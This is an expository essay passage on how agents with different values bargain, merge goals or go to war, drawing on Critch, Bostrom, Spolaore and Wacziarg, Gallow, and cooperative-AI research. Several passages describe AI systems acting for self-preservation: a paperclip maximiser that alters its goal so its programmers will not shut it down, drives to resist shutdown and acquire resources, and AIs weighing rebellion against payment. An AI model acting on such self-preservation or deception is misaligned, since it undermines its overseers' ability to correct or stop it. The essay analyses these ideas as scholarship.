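Rivals with different goals could also agree to combine them. Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 100 units. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and the war would destroy 20 units. The winner would take the remaining 80, so A can expect 56 from fighting and B 24.

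They could instead hand power to a successor that wants a compromise between their goals, or each adopt that compromise as its own goal. If the successor devotes 70 units of resources to A's goal and 30 to B's, A's goal gets 14 more units than A could expect from war, and B's gets 6 more than B could expect.

A treaty with the same terms would look just as good at first, but suppose A later grows until it would win a war with probability 0.9. War would then give A 72 units on average, so A would gain by breaking the treaty. A *value merger* removes this temptation, because the successor cares about both A's and B's goals and has no reason to take from one to give to the other. A merger could solve the problem that Powell identifies as a cause of many wars, if each side could check that the other had really merged.

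A merged goal is usually written as a weighted sum. If *U*A and *U*B measure how well an outcome serves each side, the successor chooses the outcome that maximizes *w*A*U*A + *w*B*U*B, where the weights *w*A and *w*B add up to 1.

A side's weight can differ from the share of resources spent on its goal. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and each side values every unit as much as the last. A unit spent on A's goal then adds 0.7 to the total, while a unit spent on B's adds 0.3, so the successor spends all 100 units on A's goal, and B would do better by fighting.

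The parties could avoid this by drawing lots before the merger, with a 70 per cent chance that the successor would serve only A's goal and a 30 per cent chance that it would serve only B's. The lottery would be as much of a gamble as war, but it would destroy nothing. They would not need a lottery if each side valued extra resources less as it got more of them. If every doubling of a side's resources is worth the same amount to that side, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 produce exactly a 70 to 30 split.

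### Mergers between parties who disagree about facts

Fixed weights also work badly when the parties expect different things to happen. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows this with two people, Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

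If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. They can do better by agreeing that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch proves that a robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this agreement, and that whatever weights it uses, at least one of the two expects less than 27.

The robot has to change the weights as it learns. Critch's theorem says that any policy that is efficient when each player judges it by their own beliefs multiplies each player's weight by the probability that player assigned to what the robot later observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. The robot gives Alice the whole cake whenever her weight is above two thirds, so she gets it.

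The same rule could apply to A and B, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose their successor observes something that A had thought 20 per cent likely and B 80 per cent likely. The weights are now in the ratio 0.14 to 0.24, so the weight on A's goal falls from 0.7 to 0.37. A second observation with the same probabilities lowers it to 0.13.

Minds that draw different conclusions from the same evidence posed a problem for Clifton's list of the causes of conflict, because each could be confident of winning a war. The same disagreement makes the terms of a merger more attractive, since each side expects to gain influence as events prove it right. But they cannot both be right, and the side that predicts worse gradually loses its influence over the future, even if its goals are harmless.

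Critch assumes that each side knows what the other believes and has decided not to change its mind. This would often be unrealistic, because if B had seen something that A had not, A would want to learn it before the merger and might give up some of its weight in exchange.

### Agents that alter their own goals

An agent usually has good reason to keep its goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to want thumbtacks instead would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is normally the one it already has. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an exception. An agent may gain by changing its goal if it cares how others treat it, they can at least partly see what it wants, and the change serves its old goal better than keeping that goal would.

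In their story, programmers fear a paperclip maximiser and may turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once they could no longer turn it off. It therefore rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and makes its code easier for them to check. It will make fewer paperclips than if it were free to do as it liked, but more than if they turned it off.

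Miller and colleagues see this as a limit on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They accept that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in some environment, but deny that almost any pairing is possible in every environment. An intelligent agent among powerful neighbours may see advantages in changing its goal that a less intelligent one would miss.

Agents would not always want to make themselves trustworthy. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they are unsure which it is, they only raid the fields. Suppose the agent loses 3 if the fields are raided and 10 if the castle is destroyed. An agent that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals weakness, and it loses 5 on average. An agent known to be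 a liar loses only 3, because the attackers learn nothing from what it says and so only raid the fields.

A series of mergers can also destroy the goal it was meant to serve. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser merge, giving each goal half the weight. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under the merged goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser accepted both changes willingly, and now works to eliminate paperclips.

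To prevent this, it could have added a condition to the first merger barring any later change that did not also benefit its original goal. In this example, though, that condition might have led to the war that the second merger avoided, a drawback that Miller and colleagues do not discuss.

Fierce competition could also push agents towards the same goal without any merger. Miller and colleagues imagine many agents with the same technology, each so close to starvation that a slight disadvantage is fatal. If giving a little less weight to its original goal makes an agent a more attractive ally, every agent has to do so to survive. Unless they can agree to limit this competition, the survivors may end up with almost identical goals, in which their original aims have very little weight.

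This would be a poor route to peace. Agents that all want to survive may still compete for the same energy. Their goals also might not become the same. Miller and colleagues point out that aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against one another, so a mixture of the two could persist.

### Who sets the weights

In the example of A and B, both sides would rather accept any division that gives A between 56 and 76 units than go to war. Within that range, whatever one side gains the other loses, so they could still fight over the terms of a merger. A would refuse an equal division, because it can expect 56 units from war. Requiring the merger to be efficient does not settle the terms either, because, as Critch notes, a machine that served only one side would also be efficient.

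Each side also has a reason to exaggerate what it would get without a deal, or how much it cares about the outcome. A weighted sum requires a common scale, so if B successfully exaggerates all its values tenfold, a weight of 0.3 has the effect of a weight of 3. Miller and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an agent rewrites its own goals before the talks so that it would hate to receive less than 80 per cent. If both sides do this, no deal is possible.

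The argument for a merger is that every treaty raises the same problems, while a merger raises them only once. But each side will also worry more about the terms, since it cannot renegotiate them later. Those who would lose any war can expect very little weight in the merger. Bostrom suggests that a singleton formed before anyone has a decisive lead might share the benefits more equally. The best time to agree may therefore be before anyone knows who will become strongest.

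### Mistakes without a way back

If an independent state adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Bostrom concedes that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures, because it would have no independent neighbours. Surveillance and mind control might let it rule forever. Shulman has the same worry about superorganisms. A government with unlimited copies of a loyal official could assign one to watch each resident, either to protect a liberal constitution or to enforce a permanent tyranny.

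Suppose, as a rough illustration, that any government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. Ten independent societies would on average lose as much to tyranny as one singleton, but it is extremely unlikely that all ten would become tyrannies, and those that stayed free could help the others. If the ten societies also have a 5 per cent chance in each century of a war that ruins them all, the chance of such a war over twenty centuries is about 64 per cent. A singleton would then be safer, but it would not be if the risk of war were small enough. The case for a singleton therefore depends on how likely war is between independent powers, which is disputed.

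Bostrom replies that a good singleton could make up for the loss of rivals by deliberately keeping many different societies within it, so that they could learn from one another's mistakes. This would also answer part of Ćirković's charge that attempts to impose uniformity lead to repression. But these societies would exist only as long as the singleton allowed them to, and a bad singleton could abolish them. Joint teams like Shulman's would be better protection, at least until one group gained control of all the others.

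Mergers preserve some kinds of diversity better than others. Miller and colleagues note that when two agents average their goals, one takes on whatever weight the other gives up on paperclips, so the total weight on paperclips does not fall. A person who wants to go on living and choosing for herself has more to lose. She would need the merged successor to protect her life and freedom, because it could not enjoy them for her.

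### How similar values would have to be

Some people fear that even a small error in the values of a very powerful agent would lead to a future worth almost nothing. Suppose one person values only happiness, and another values happiness and variety. They might agree about nearly every policy in their town. But if the first could rearrange a galaxy, she might fill it with identical happy minds, which the second would consider a terrible waste.

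In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks how far this reasoning extends. If a slight difference in values makes an artificial mind too dangerous to trust with the future, most humans may be too dangerous as well, since their values also differ from one another's. Each person would then be something like a paperclip maximiser to the others. People's values also change, so the reasoning could even give someone grounds to distrust her future self. Carlsmith thinks the right amount of mistrust in each case is debatable.

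His argument is a serious objection to the view that peace requires everyone to have the same values. Humans have never all had the same values, so differences in values cannot by themselves make war inevitable. The argument is a weaker objection to mergers, which are meant for parties who want different things. In the galaxy case, the two people could each take half, or agree to fill it with happy minds of many kinds. A singleton that only prevented violence would need even less agreement, because its subjects would have to accept its rules but could still disagree about what makes a future good.

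## Whether different values give more or fewer things to fight over

Whether different values lead to more quarrels or fewer depends on what the parties are quarrelling about. Two people who disagree about how to use a galaxy can each take half of it, but they cannot divide a law that both have to obey.

In *War and Relatedness* (2013), the economists Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg explain this with two people in a room that contains a chicken sandwich, a ham sandwich and one television. If both people like ham, they may fight over the ham sandwich, but if one prefers chicken, they have no reason to. Both can watch the television at once, but only the same programme, so people with similar tastes will agree on one, while people with different tastes may fight over the remote control.

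The sandwich is a *rival good*, because if one person eats it, the other cannot. Territory and energy are rival goods too. The choice of programme is a *shared good*, a single state of affairs that everyone has to live with, like a country's official religion or the Earth's climate.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson remarks on sea views, a rival good. Rich newcomers who prefer mountains would raise coastal prices much less than those who love the sea, so someone who mainly fears being outbid should hope for neighbours with different values.

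### Related nations fight more often

Spolaore and Wacziarg compared wars between countries with their populations' ancestry and found that countries with more closely related populations were more likely to fight each other. Many writers had expected the opposite. The sociologist William Sumner, for example, linked ethnic differences to "war and plunder" in 1906.

Spolaore and Wacziarg measured ancestry by genetic distance. Some genes make no difference to survival, and random changes in them build up at a fairly steady rate, so the differences between two populations in these genes show roughly how long ago the two were a single population. Spolaore and Wacziarg assume that populations inherit tastes and customs from their ancestors with some variation, so those that separated recently will tend to want similar things. They do not claim that the genes themselves cause wars. Of the 42 populations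 in their data, the Danes and the English are the closest pair, and the Mbuti of central Africa and the people of Papua New Guinea are the furthest apart.

The main sample covers 13,175 pairs of countries between 1816 and 2001. Of these, 744 had at least one military conflict in that time, and 275 fought a war that killed more than 1,000 people in battle. More than half of the pairs that went to war were in the most closely related quarter of the sample. Only 10 were in the least related quarter, and 7 of those involved South Africa, whose rulers at the time were mostly of European descent although most of its people were not.

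Related peoples often live near each other, and neighbours have more chances to fight. Without controlling for this, an increase of one standard deviation in genetic distance (a typical difference between pairs) goes with a 69 per cent lower chance of ever having been in conflict. When Spolaore and Wacziarg controlled for shared borders, distance, access to a common sea, colonial history and several similar factors, the figure fell to 23.84 per cent. The average chance of conflict is only 5.65 per cent, so this relative reduction lowers it to about 4.3 per cent.

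This estimate could still be distorted if past conquests mixed populations, so that war made countries related rather than the other way around, or if some populations were matched to the wrong countries. Spolaore and Wacziarg therefore used genetic distance in 1500 as an *instrument*, relying only on the part of today's distance that the older distance predicts. For Australia, the older distance is based on Aboriginal Australians instead of the descendants of English settlers. The estimated effect rose to 36.79 per cent, which would reduce the average chance to about 3.6 per cent.

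The effect also appeared within Europe, and after the Cold War. It survived controls for trade, democracy, income and military strength, although it was smaller when each year's risk of conflict was considered separately. Religious differences were also associated with less conflict, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that civilisations fight because their faiths clash.

The journal version of the paper, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2016), adds a second explanation. A ruler has to govern the people they conquer, and people who resemble the ruler's existing subjects will disagree less with those subjects about how to govern. Rulers therefore have more to gain from conquering populations like their own. The evidence for the two explanations comes from conflicts over natural resources and from changes of territory, including decolonisation. The second explanation would apply to posthumans who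 wanted subjects, but not to those who only wanted a planet's matter.

### From a common taste to a war

A small model shows how similar tastes could lead to war. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to a state that especially wants that kind of land and 40 to a state that does not. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, and would suffer damage worth 30 by fighting. A state that especially wants the land can expect 50 − 30 = 20 from fighting, while one that does not can expect 20 − 30 = −10 and would rather give way, so war breaks out only if both especially want the land.

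In Spolaore and Wacziarg's model, every population prefers one of two kinds of land. If each new population keeps its parent's preference with probability 0.9, two populations with the same parent have the same preference with probability 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²). For two that share only a grandparent, the probability is about 0.70. Since the disputed land is equally likely to be of either kind, the chance of war is half of these figures, or 41 per cent for the siblings and 35 per cent for the cousins.

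Fearon's usual objection applies here too, because war is worth only 20 to each keen state and both would do better to divide the land.

An earlier version of the paper, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2010), partly answers this objection. In that version the states can bargain, but whoever attacks first is more likely to win. If a surprise attack raises a state's chance of winning by 10 percentage points but loses it 8 units of value, the state gains by attacking when everything in dispute is worth more than 80 units. Similarity only raises the stakes. Because related populations care about more of the same issues, they are more likely to pass that threshold and end up in the position of Fearon's gunslingers.

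### Groups that share a government

Countries can often ignore how other countries govern themselves, but groups within a country have to live under the same government. In *Ethnicity and Conflict*, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012) studied civil conflict in 138 countries between 1960 and 2008. They distinguish prizes such as political power and religious dominance, which affect everyone, from prizes such as oil revenue, which the winners divide among themselves.

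They use two main measures of ethnic division. *Fractionalization* is the chance that two randomly chosen citizens belong to different groups, regardless of how different the groups are. *Polarization* also depends on the distance between groups, which Esteban and colleagues estimate from how distantly the groups' languages are related. It is the sum of *n*ᵢ² × *n*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ over every ordered pair of groups, where *n* is a group's share of the population and *d* is the distance between the two groups.

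If a country has two equal groups at a distance of 1, its fractionalization is 0.5 and its polarization is 0.25. With ten equal groups at the same distance from one another, fractionalization rises to 0.9 but polarization falls to 0.09. Halving the distances would halve polarization in both cases and leave fractionalization unchanged.

Polarization and fractionalization were both associated with more conflict. If a country moved from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarization and was otherwise average, its estimated chance of conflict in a five-year period would rise from about 13 to 29 per cent. The same change in fractionalization would raise it from about 12 to 25 per cent. Polarization mattered more where rulers had few limits on their power, which made control of the state more valuable. Fractionalization mattered more in countries with a lot of oil.

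This supports the half of the argument about the television, but gives less support to the half about the sandwiches. In the theory that Esteban and colleagues tested, the distance between groups makes fights over divisible wealth neither more nor less likely. Oil money, unlike a ham sandwich, appeals to people with almost any taste.

Guarnieri (2025), in *Cultural Distance and Ethnic Civil Conflict*, tests the distinction more directly in Africa. In the 2023 working paper, Guarnieri followed 265 ethnic groups in 44 countries from 1961 to 2017 and examined how each responded when power passed from one ethnic group to another. Groups that were culturally further from the new rulers than from the old ones, as measured by language, became more likely to fight for control of the government, while groups that were closer to the new rulers did not. Cultural distance was not associated with more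 fighting over territory.

This is better evidence than a comparison of different countries. A group keeps its homeland and its history when the government changes, so neither can explain why it rebels under one set of rulers and not under another. Losing power might explain it, because a group that drops out of government usually becomes more distant from it at the same time. Guarnieri controlled for the loss of power and still found that distance had an effect.

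### States with opposed ideologies

Independent states can also treat each other's governments as a shared good. In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), the political scientist Mark Haas argues that leaders feel more threatened by states whose ideology is further from their own, partly because they expect a rival ideology's success abroad to encourage its supporters at home. In *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010), John Owen counts about two hundred cases over five centuries in which one state used force to change or preserve another's form of government. Many came during long struggles between Catholics and Protestants, monarchists and republicans, or communists and their opponents.

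Closely related peoples can have opposing ideologies, which may explain why these findings appear to contradict those of Spolaore and Wacziarg. When revolutionary France fought Austria and Prussia in the 1790s, the three peoples were closely related, but their governments had opposite ideas about kings. The French republic alarmed the monarch in Vienna because his own subjects might copy it. Posthumans who exchange ideas could alarm each other in the same way, though the risk would be smaller between minds too different to convert each other.

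### Whether relatedness is really contact

Related nations may fight more because they interact more, regardless of what they want. Spolaore and Wacziarg acknowledged in 2010 that related populations interact more. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, suggested that genetic distance measures contact between nations better than distance on a map does, since Greece is very close to Libya, and Saudi Arabia to Sudan.

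The controls for geography remove some of this problem, as the fall from 69 to 24 per cent suggests, but they cannot capture every old trade route or royal marriage. The instrument does not help much either, because peoples who were closely related in 1500 had often been in contact for centuries, and many have stayed in contact since.

Two details also fit the contact explanation. In the 2010 version, the effect of genetic distance was larger for disputes that were not about territory, even though shared tastes for land should matter most in disputes over territory. In the 2013 version, Spolaore and Wacziarg found some sign that the effect was reversed between countries that share a border, where contact is almost certain. They caution against giving this result much weight, because few pairs of countries are neighbors.

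If contact is the real cause, posthuman civilisations around distant stars might have few disputes because they rarely meet, as Danaher argued, but two very different posthuman species in the same solar system could not expect their differences to prevent conflict between them.

The human evidence also covers a very small range of differences. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, compared surveys of values from 76 countries and found that values vary more within ethnic groups than between them. All humans also need water, food and breathable air. Posthumans could differ much more. A biological species might want warm planets with oceans, while digital minds might prefer cold, airless places where it is easier to cool computers. They would then have less reason to fight over places to live than any two human nations have had.

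### Different ends and the same means

The two people in the room may still quarrel if they have to buy their sandwiches and there is only one banknote on the table. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Even a machine built only to play chess could play better with more computers, and could not play at all if someone switched it off.

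In 2012, Bostrom developed this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. His examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A civilisation that wants choirs and one that wants paperclips have no use for each other's products, but both need energy and matter to make their own.

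If the thesis is right, differences in values reduce rivalry over finished goods but not over the resources needed to make them. Hanson's mountain lovers would not want the beach, but they would still compete with everyone else for builders and cement. In the example of the two civilisations, the third star would be worth fighting over however different they had become, just as ethnic groups that would spend oil money on different things all have reason to want the oil.

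The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*. He asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its final desires were chosen at random. He finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards options that leave more choices open later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including resources.

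A small example shows the bias towards open options. Suppose a civilisation can either leave a star alone, which leads to one outcome, or build a power station there and then choose between two others. If it is equally likely to rank any of the three outcomes highest, it will build the station with probability two thirds, because two of the three outcomes require it. If the station could be used in only one way, the probability would be a half. The civilisation is more likely to build in the first case because the station gives it more choices, not because it values energy for its own sake.

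A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that energy nearly always provides more choices. Minds also rarely start with random desires. People build machines to get things done, and natural selection favours creatures that gather what they need to reproduce, so most actual minds will probably have goals that take resources. A civilisation that has crossed several light-years to reach another star is even more likely to have such goals. Gallow's argument weakens the claim that almost every *possible* mind would want the same things, but it does much less to show that the civilisations likely to meet at the third star would want different things.

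### Goals that can be satisfied

Competition for resources also depends on how much each side can use. If 100 star systems are within reach, and one civilisation can use only 30 and another only 40, they have nothing to fight over. If the first would instead always gain from having more, it would want the other's 40 too, but an agreement should still be easy because the other has no reason to ask for more than 40. Only if both always want more is every system held by one a loss to the other.

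Even then, the incentive to fight depends on how much each additional system is worth. Suppose two such civilisations dispute 1,024 systems and are equally likely to win a war that would leave the loser with one. If every system is worth the same, war and an equal division both give each side an average of 512, and peace is better only because it avoids the damage done by fighting. If instead each doubling adds one point, an equal division gives each side 9 points. War gives an average of only about 5, because the winner's systems are worth about 10 points and the loser's one system is worth 0, so both sides have a strong reason to divide the systems.

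Beings with limited goals may still want a lot of resources. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check. A civilisation that needs 30 systems might take another 30 to defend itself against its neighbours. Its needs may also grow with its population, even if each member wants very little.

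Similar goals do not always create rivalry over resources either. Two people who want to eat the same ham sandwich are rivals because each wants it for himself. But two paperclip maximisers that want as many paperclips as possible, anywhere and made by anyone, could pool their energy without caring which of them used it. If a civilisation minds what others do on their own planets, however, those planets become shared goods.

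The table shows how many disputes to expect in each case, not how many wars.

| | Rival goods, such as land and energy | Shared goods, such as a common law |
|---|---|---|
| Similar goals | Many disputes if each side wants the goods for itself, but few if both want the same result and do not mind who produces it | Few disputes, because both sides would choose much the same thing |
| Different goals | Few disputes over things that only one side wants, but many over energy and other common means, unless there is enough to satisfy both | Many disputes, and more of them as the goals move further apart |

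## Motives that make agreements fail

A dispute over a star system or a common law leads to war only if the parties fail to settle it, and some motives make a settlement harder to find. In the example of the third star, A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would suffer losses of 10, so both prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. That range assumes that each side cares only about its own share and its own losses, does not enjoy gambling, and would give up anything for enough of something else. Clifton calls motives that shrink this range *conflict-prone preferences*.

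### Spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least in some conditions, wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. Such an agent minds a war less because the war also hurts its enemy, and enjoys victory more because its enemy ends up with less.

Suppose each side subtracts *s* times the other's payoff from its own. If A receives *x* and B receives 100 − *x*, peace is worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*) to A. War gives A 50 and B 30 on average, which is worth 50 − 30*s* to A. A therefore accepts peace if *x* is at least (50 + 70*s*)/(1 + *s*). For B, peace is worth (100 − *x*) − *sx* and war is worth 30 − 50*s*, so B accepts peace if *x* is at most (70 + 50*s*)/(1 + *s*). The difference between the two limits is 20(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*).

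| Weight on the other's payoff (*s*) | Shares for A that both sides accept | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 70 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 53.3 to 66.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 to 63.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | only 60 | 0 |

When *s* is 1, each side cares only about the difference between its own payoff and the other's. War lowers both payoffs by 10, which leaves the difference unchanged, so neither side has any reason to avoid it.

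If only A is spiteful, B still accepts any division that gives A up to 70, and the range of divisions both accept has a width of 20/(1 + *s*). That range disappears only if A cares only about harming B. Spite may even help A, because at a weight of 1 the least A will accept rises from 50 to 60, and B would rather concede that than fight. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that making an AI system less spiteful could therefore get it worse terms. They expect the effect to be small, since rivals often could not tell how spiteful the system was.

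According to Macé and colleagues, a general wish to harm others is rare in humans, but a wish to punish apparent wrongdoers is widespread. They count this as spite when the punisher wants the harm itself and not only its deterrent effect. People take revenge in laboratory games even when they know they will never meet the other player again, so deterrence does not seem to explain all revenge. Vengefulness makes accidents more dangerous. If neither civilisation is spiteful until a patrol kills some settlers by mistake, and both then have a spite weight of 0.5, the range of agreements both would accept shrinks by two thirds just when they most need a settlement.

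### Refusing ever to forgive

Clifton describes an unforgiving agent as one that would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement but the one it wants. If A insists on 65 and B insists on 45, they will fight, as the robot fleets with incompatible orders did. The governments that sent the fleets would regret the war, since each would have given different orders if it had known the other's, but unforgiving agents would not regret it, because each prefers war to giving way.

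A milder version of this motive is useful in trade, where the threat of never dealing with a cheat again helps keep both sides honest. But a party that never forgives will also stop trading if it wrongly believes it was cheated. If each round of trade carries a 1 per cent chance that one side makes this mistake, the relationship has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 rounds.

Training might not correct such harshness. Macé and colleagues point out that if artificial agents learn to cooperate under the threat of endless punishment, nobody cheats and the punishment never happens. The agents then get no signal that the punishment is too severe, and may carry it out the first time something goes wrong in the real world.

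### A taste for risk

Suppose that both civilisations like to gamble, because each values a share of the planets in proportion to the square of its size. All the planets are then worth 100, but half of them are worth only 25. War is still worth 50 to A and 30 to B. A now needs about 71 per cent of the planets to prefer peace, and B needs about 55 per cent, so no division can satisfy both.

They could still draw lots, with the winner taking everything. A lottery that gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than war. A taste for risk can therefore rule out every peaceful division and leave lotteries as the only peaceful option, but the loser may refuse to honour the result.

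Caution has the opposite effect. If value rose as the square root of the share, so that a quarter of the planets were worth half as much as all of them, both sides would prefer peace at any division that gave A between 25 and 91 per cent. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes building AI systems that are cautious about resources for a similar reason. A very cautious system would value a modest payment almost as much as an enormous one, so it would cooperate if it thought humans were more likely to pay it than a rebellion was to succeed. The proposal would not restrain a system that was almost certain to win.

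### Stakes that are sacred or indivisible

A lottery could also settle the dispute over the wreck of the ancestral ship, which neither side can divide. But a lottery is much harder to agree on when both sides value the wreck far more than what a war would destroy. Suppose both civilisations value it at 10,000 instead of 100, and each would still lose only 10 by fighting. If both think A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, A accepts a lottery only if it gives A at least a 59.9 per cent chance of getting the wreck, and B accepts only if it gives A at most 60.1 per cent. If A instead thought its chance of winning a war was 61 per cent, no lottery would satisfy both.

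People may refuse to put a price on something they hold sacred. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about peace deals that required painful concessions. Among those who considered the issue sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced both. In such cases, the side-payments that Fearon relies on can make agreement less likely.

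A lottery may cause similar offence. Believers might think it honourable to lose the wreck in battle but a betrayal to give it up after losing a lottery. Suppose the wreck is again worth 100, and for either side, losing it by lottery is worse by *h* than losing it in war. One side must lose the lottery, so the sides' combined gain from holding one instead of fighting falls from 20 to 20 − *h*. If *h* is more than 20, no lottery is better than war for both sides.

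### Caring what others do among themselves

Some parties want nothing that belongs to their neighbours but still object to how those neighbours live. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that leaving people alone can then produce a result that everyone likes less than an available alternative. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If each decides only whether he himself reads the book, the neighbour reads it, although both would prefer that the prude did.

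If a prude and his neighbour may each decide whether to read a book, the prude won't read it and the neighbour will, yet both would prefer that the prude read it instead. A society that respects both their freedom and their shared preference ends up with a circular ranking. It must rank the prude reading above the neighbour reading because both prefer it, the neighbour reading above nobody reading because that is the neighbour's decision, and nobody reading above the prude reading because that is the prude's decision. Sen proved that no rule for making collective choices can always avoid such conflicts if it lets at least two people each decide some private matter and never overrides a unanimous preference.

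The two could sign a contract in which the prude reads the book and his neighbour does not. Sen later doubted that this solves the problem, because each would be tempted to cheat. The prude could sit with the book open and not read it, and preventing this would require intrusive policing. Civilisations that disapproved of each other's private lives would have the same problem, since their inspectors would have to watch what happened in every home.

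Disapproval can also close the bargaining range. Suppose each civilisation loses *k* as long as the other keeps its way of life, and the winner of a war would abolish the loser's. War would end the winner's distress, but a treaty that left both ways of life alone would not relieve either side. This narrows the range from 20 to 20 − *k*, so it disappears when *k* reaches 20. If *k* is 25, A needs at least 65 to keep the peace, and B will allow A at most 60.

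Reforms could restore a range of divisions that both sides would accept. If each side gave up the practices that most offend the other, losing 4 itself and reducing the other's distress from 25 to 10, both would prefer peace at any division that gave A between 54 and 71. Such a deal is possible only if the practices that most offend one side are not the ones the other values most.

In Yudkowsky's science fiction story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer, and they regard this as central to morality. The Superhappies have rid themselves of pain and cannot bear that others, including human children, still feel it. The Superhappies are far more advanced than the humans and could impose whatever they liked, but they propose that all three species change.

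Under the Superhappies' plan, the Babyeaters would eat only young that had not yet become conscious, and humans would stop feeling pain. The Superhappies would adopt some of the other species' values in return, and both they and the humans would have to start eating infants that are not yet conscious. This merger of values is generous by its own standards, but the humans reject it because they judge it by the values they have now. They think that people without pain or struggle would no longer be human in the way that matters, and it doesn't comfort them that their altered descendants would be content.

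The story has two endings. In one, the Superhappies carry out their plan. In the other, the crew kills billions by destroying an inhabited star system to cut the only route to the rest of humanity. The Superhappies object to human pain as much as before, but there is peace because they can no longer reach the humans. The story illustrates a limit on mergers, though it is not evidence that such species could exist. A party may care more about keeping its values than about how well a compromise would serve those values.

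### Disagreement about what is fair

Two parties who feel no spite and both want a deal may still fail to make one because they hold different standards of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a game in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

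Someone who wants the largest total would choose Bach, which gives 5 points instead of 4. Someone who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible would choose Stravinsky. The mathematician John Nash proposed a third standard, maximizing the product of the two players' gains. By that standard, tossing a coin is better than choosing either concert outright, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5 instead of 4. Each standard treats the players impartially, so they could insist on different answers without either being selfish.

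Stastny and colleagues imagined companies that train AI systems separately and then let them meet. They tested agents in two games with one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in two where several reasonable standards conflicted. Separately trained agents usually still cooperated in the first two games. In the other two, they did slightly worse when they followed the same standard and much worse when they followed different ones.

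In one of the harder games, two agents collected coins on a grid. The most valuable coins required both agents to act together but benefited one of them more. An agent that disliked inequality would expect the one that gained less to take some extra coins as compensation. An agent that only wanted the largest total could mistake this for cheating and punish it.

Two agents that both wanted the largest total scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is the best result by either standard. When the first wanted the largest total and the second disliked inequality, they scored 0.12. With the standards swapped, they scored 0.92, presumably because the agent that got less no longer objected.

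Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accepted both standards. Each agent first checks whether the other is following a different acceptable standard, and if so picks a standard again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no acceptable standard. In the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the first agent became flexible in this way, and to 0.69 when only the second did.

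The flexible agents did worse as a result, because a flexible agent that meets a rigid one ends up following the rigid one's standard. Each party therefore has a reason to be rigid, but two rigid parties may get nothing. Yudkowsky has suggested a partial remedy, which Clifton lists among ways to make bargaining safer. Suppose B thinks the fair division of the third star gives A 60, which is 10 more than A could expect from war, but A demands 65. B could accept with a probability slightly below two thirds, so that A's average gain from the demand would be slightly less than 10. A would then gain nothing by exaggerating what it thought was fair. But if A sincerely believed 65 was fair, the two would still fight about a third of the time.

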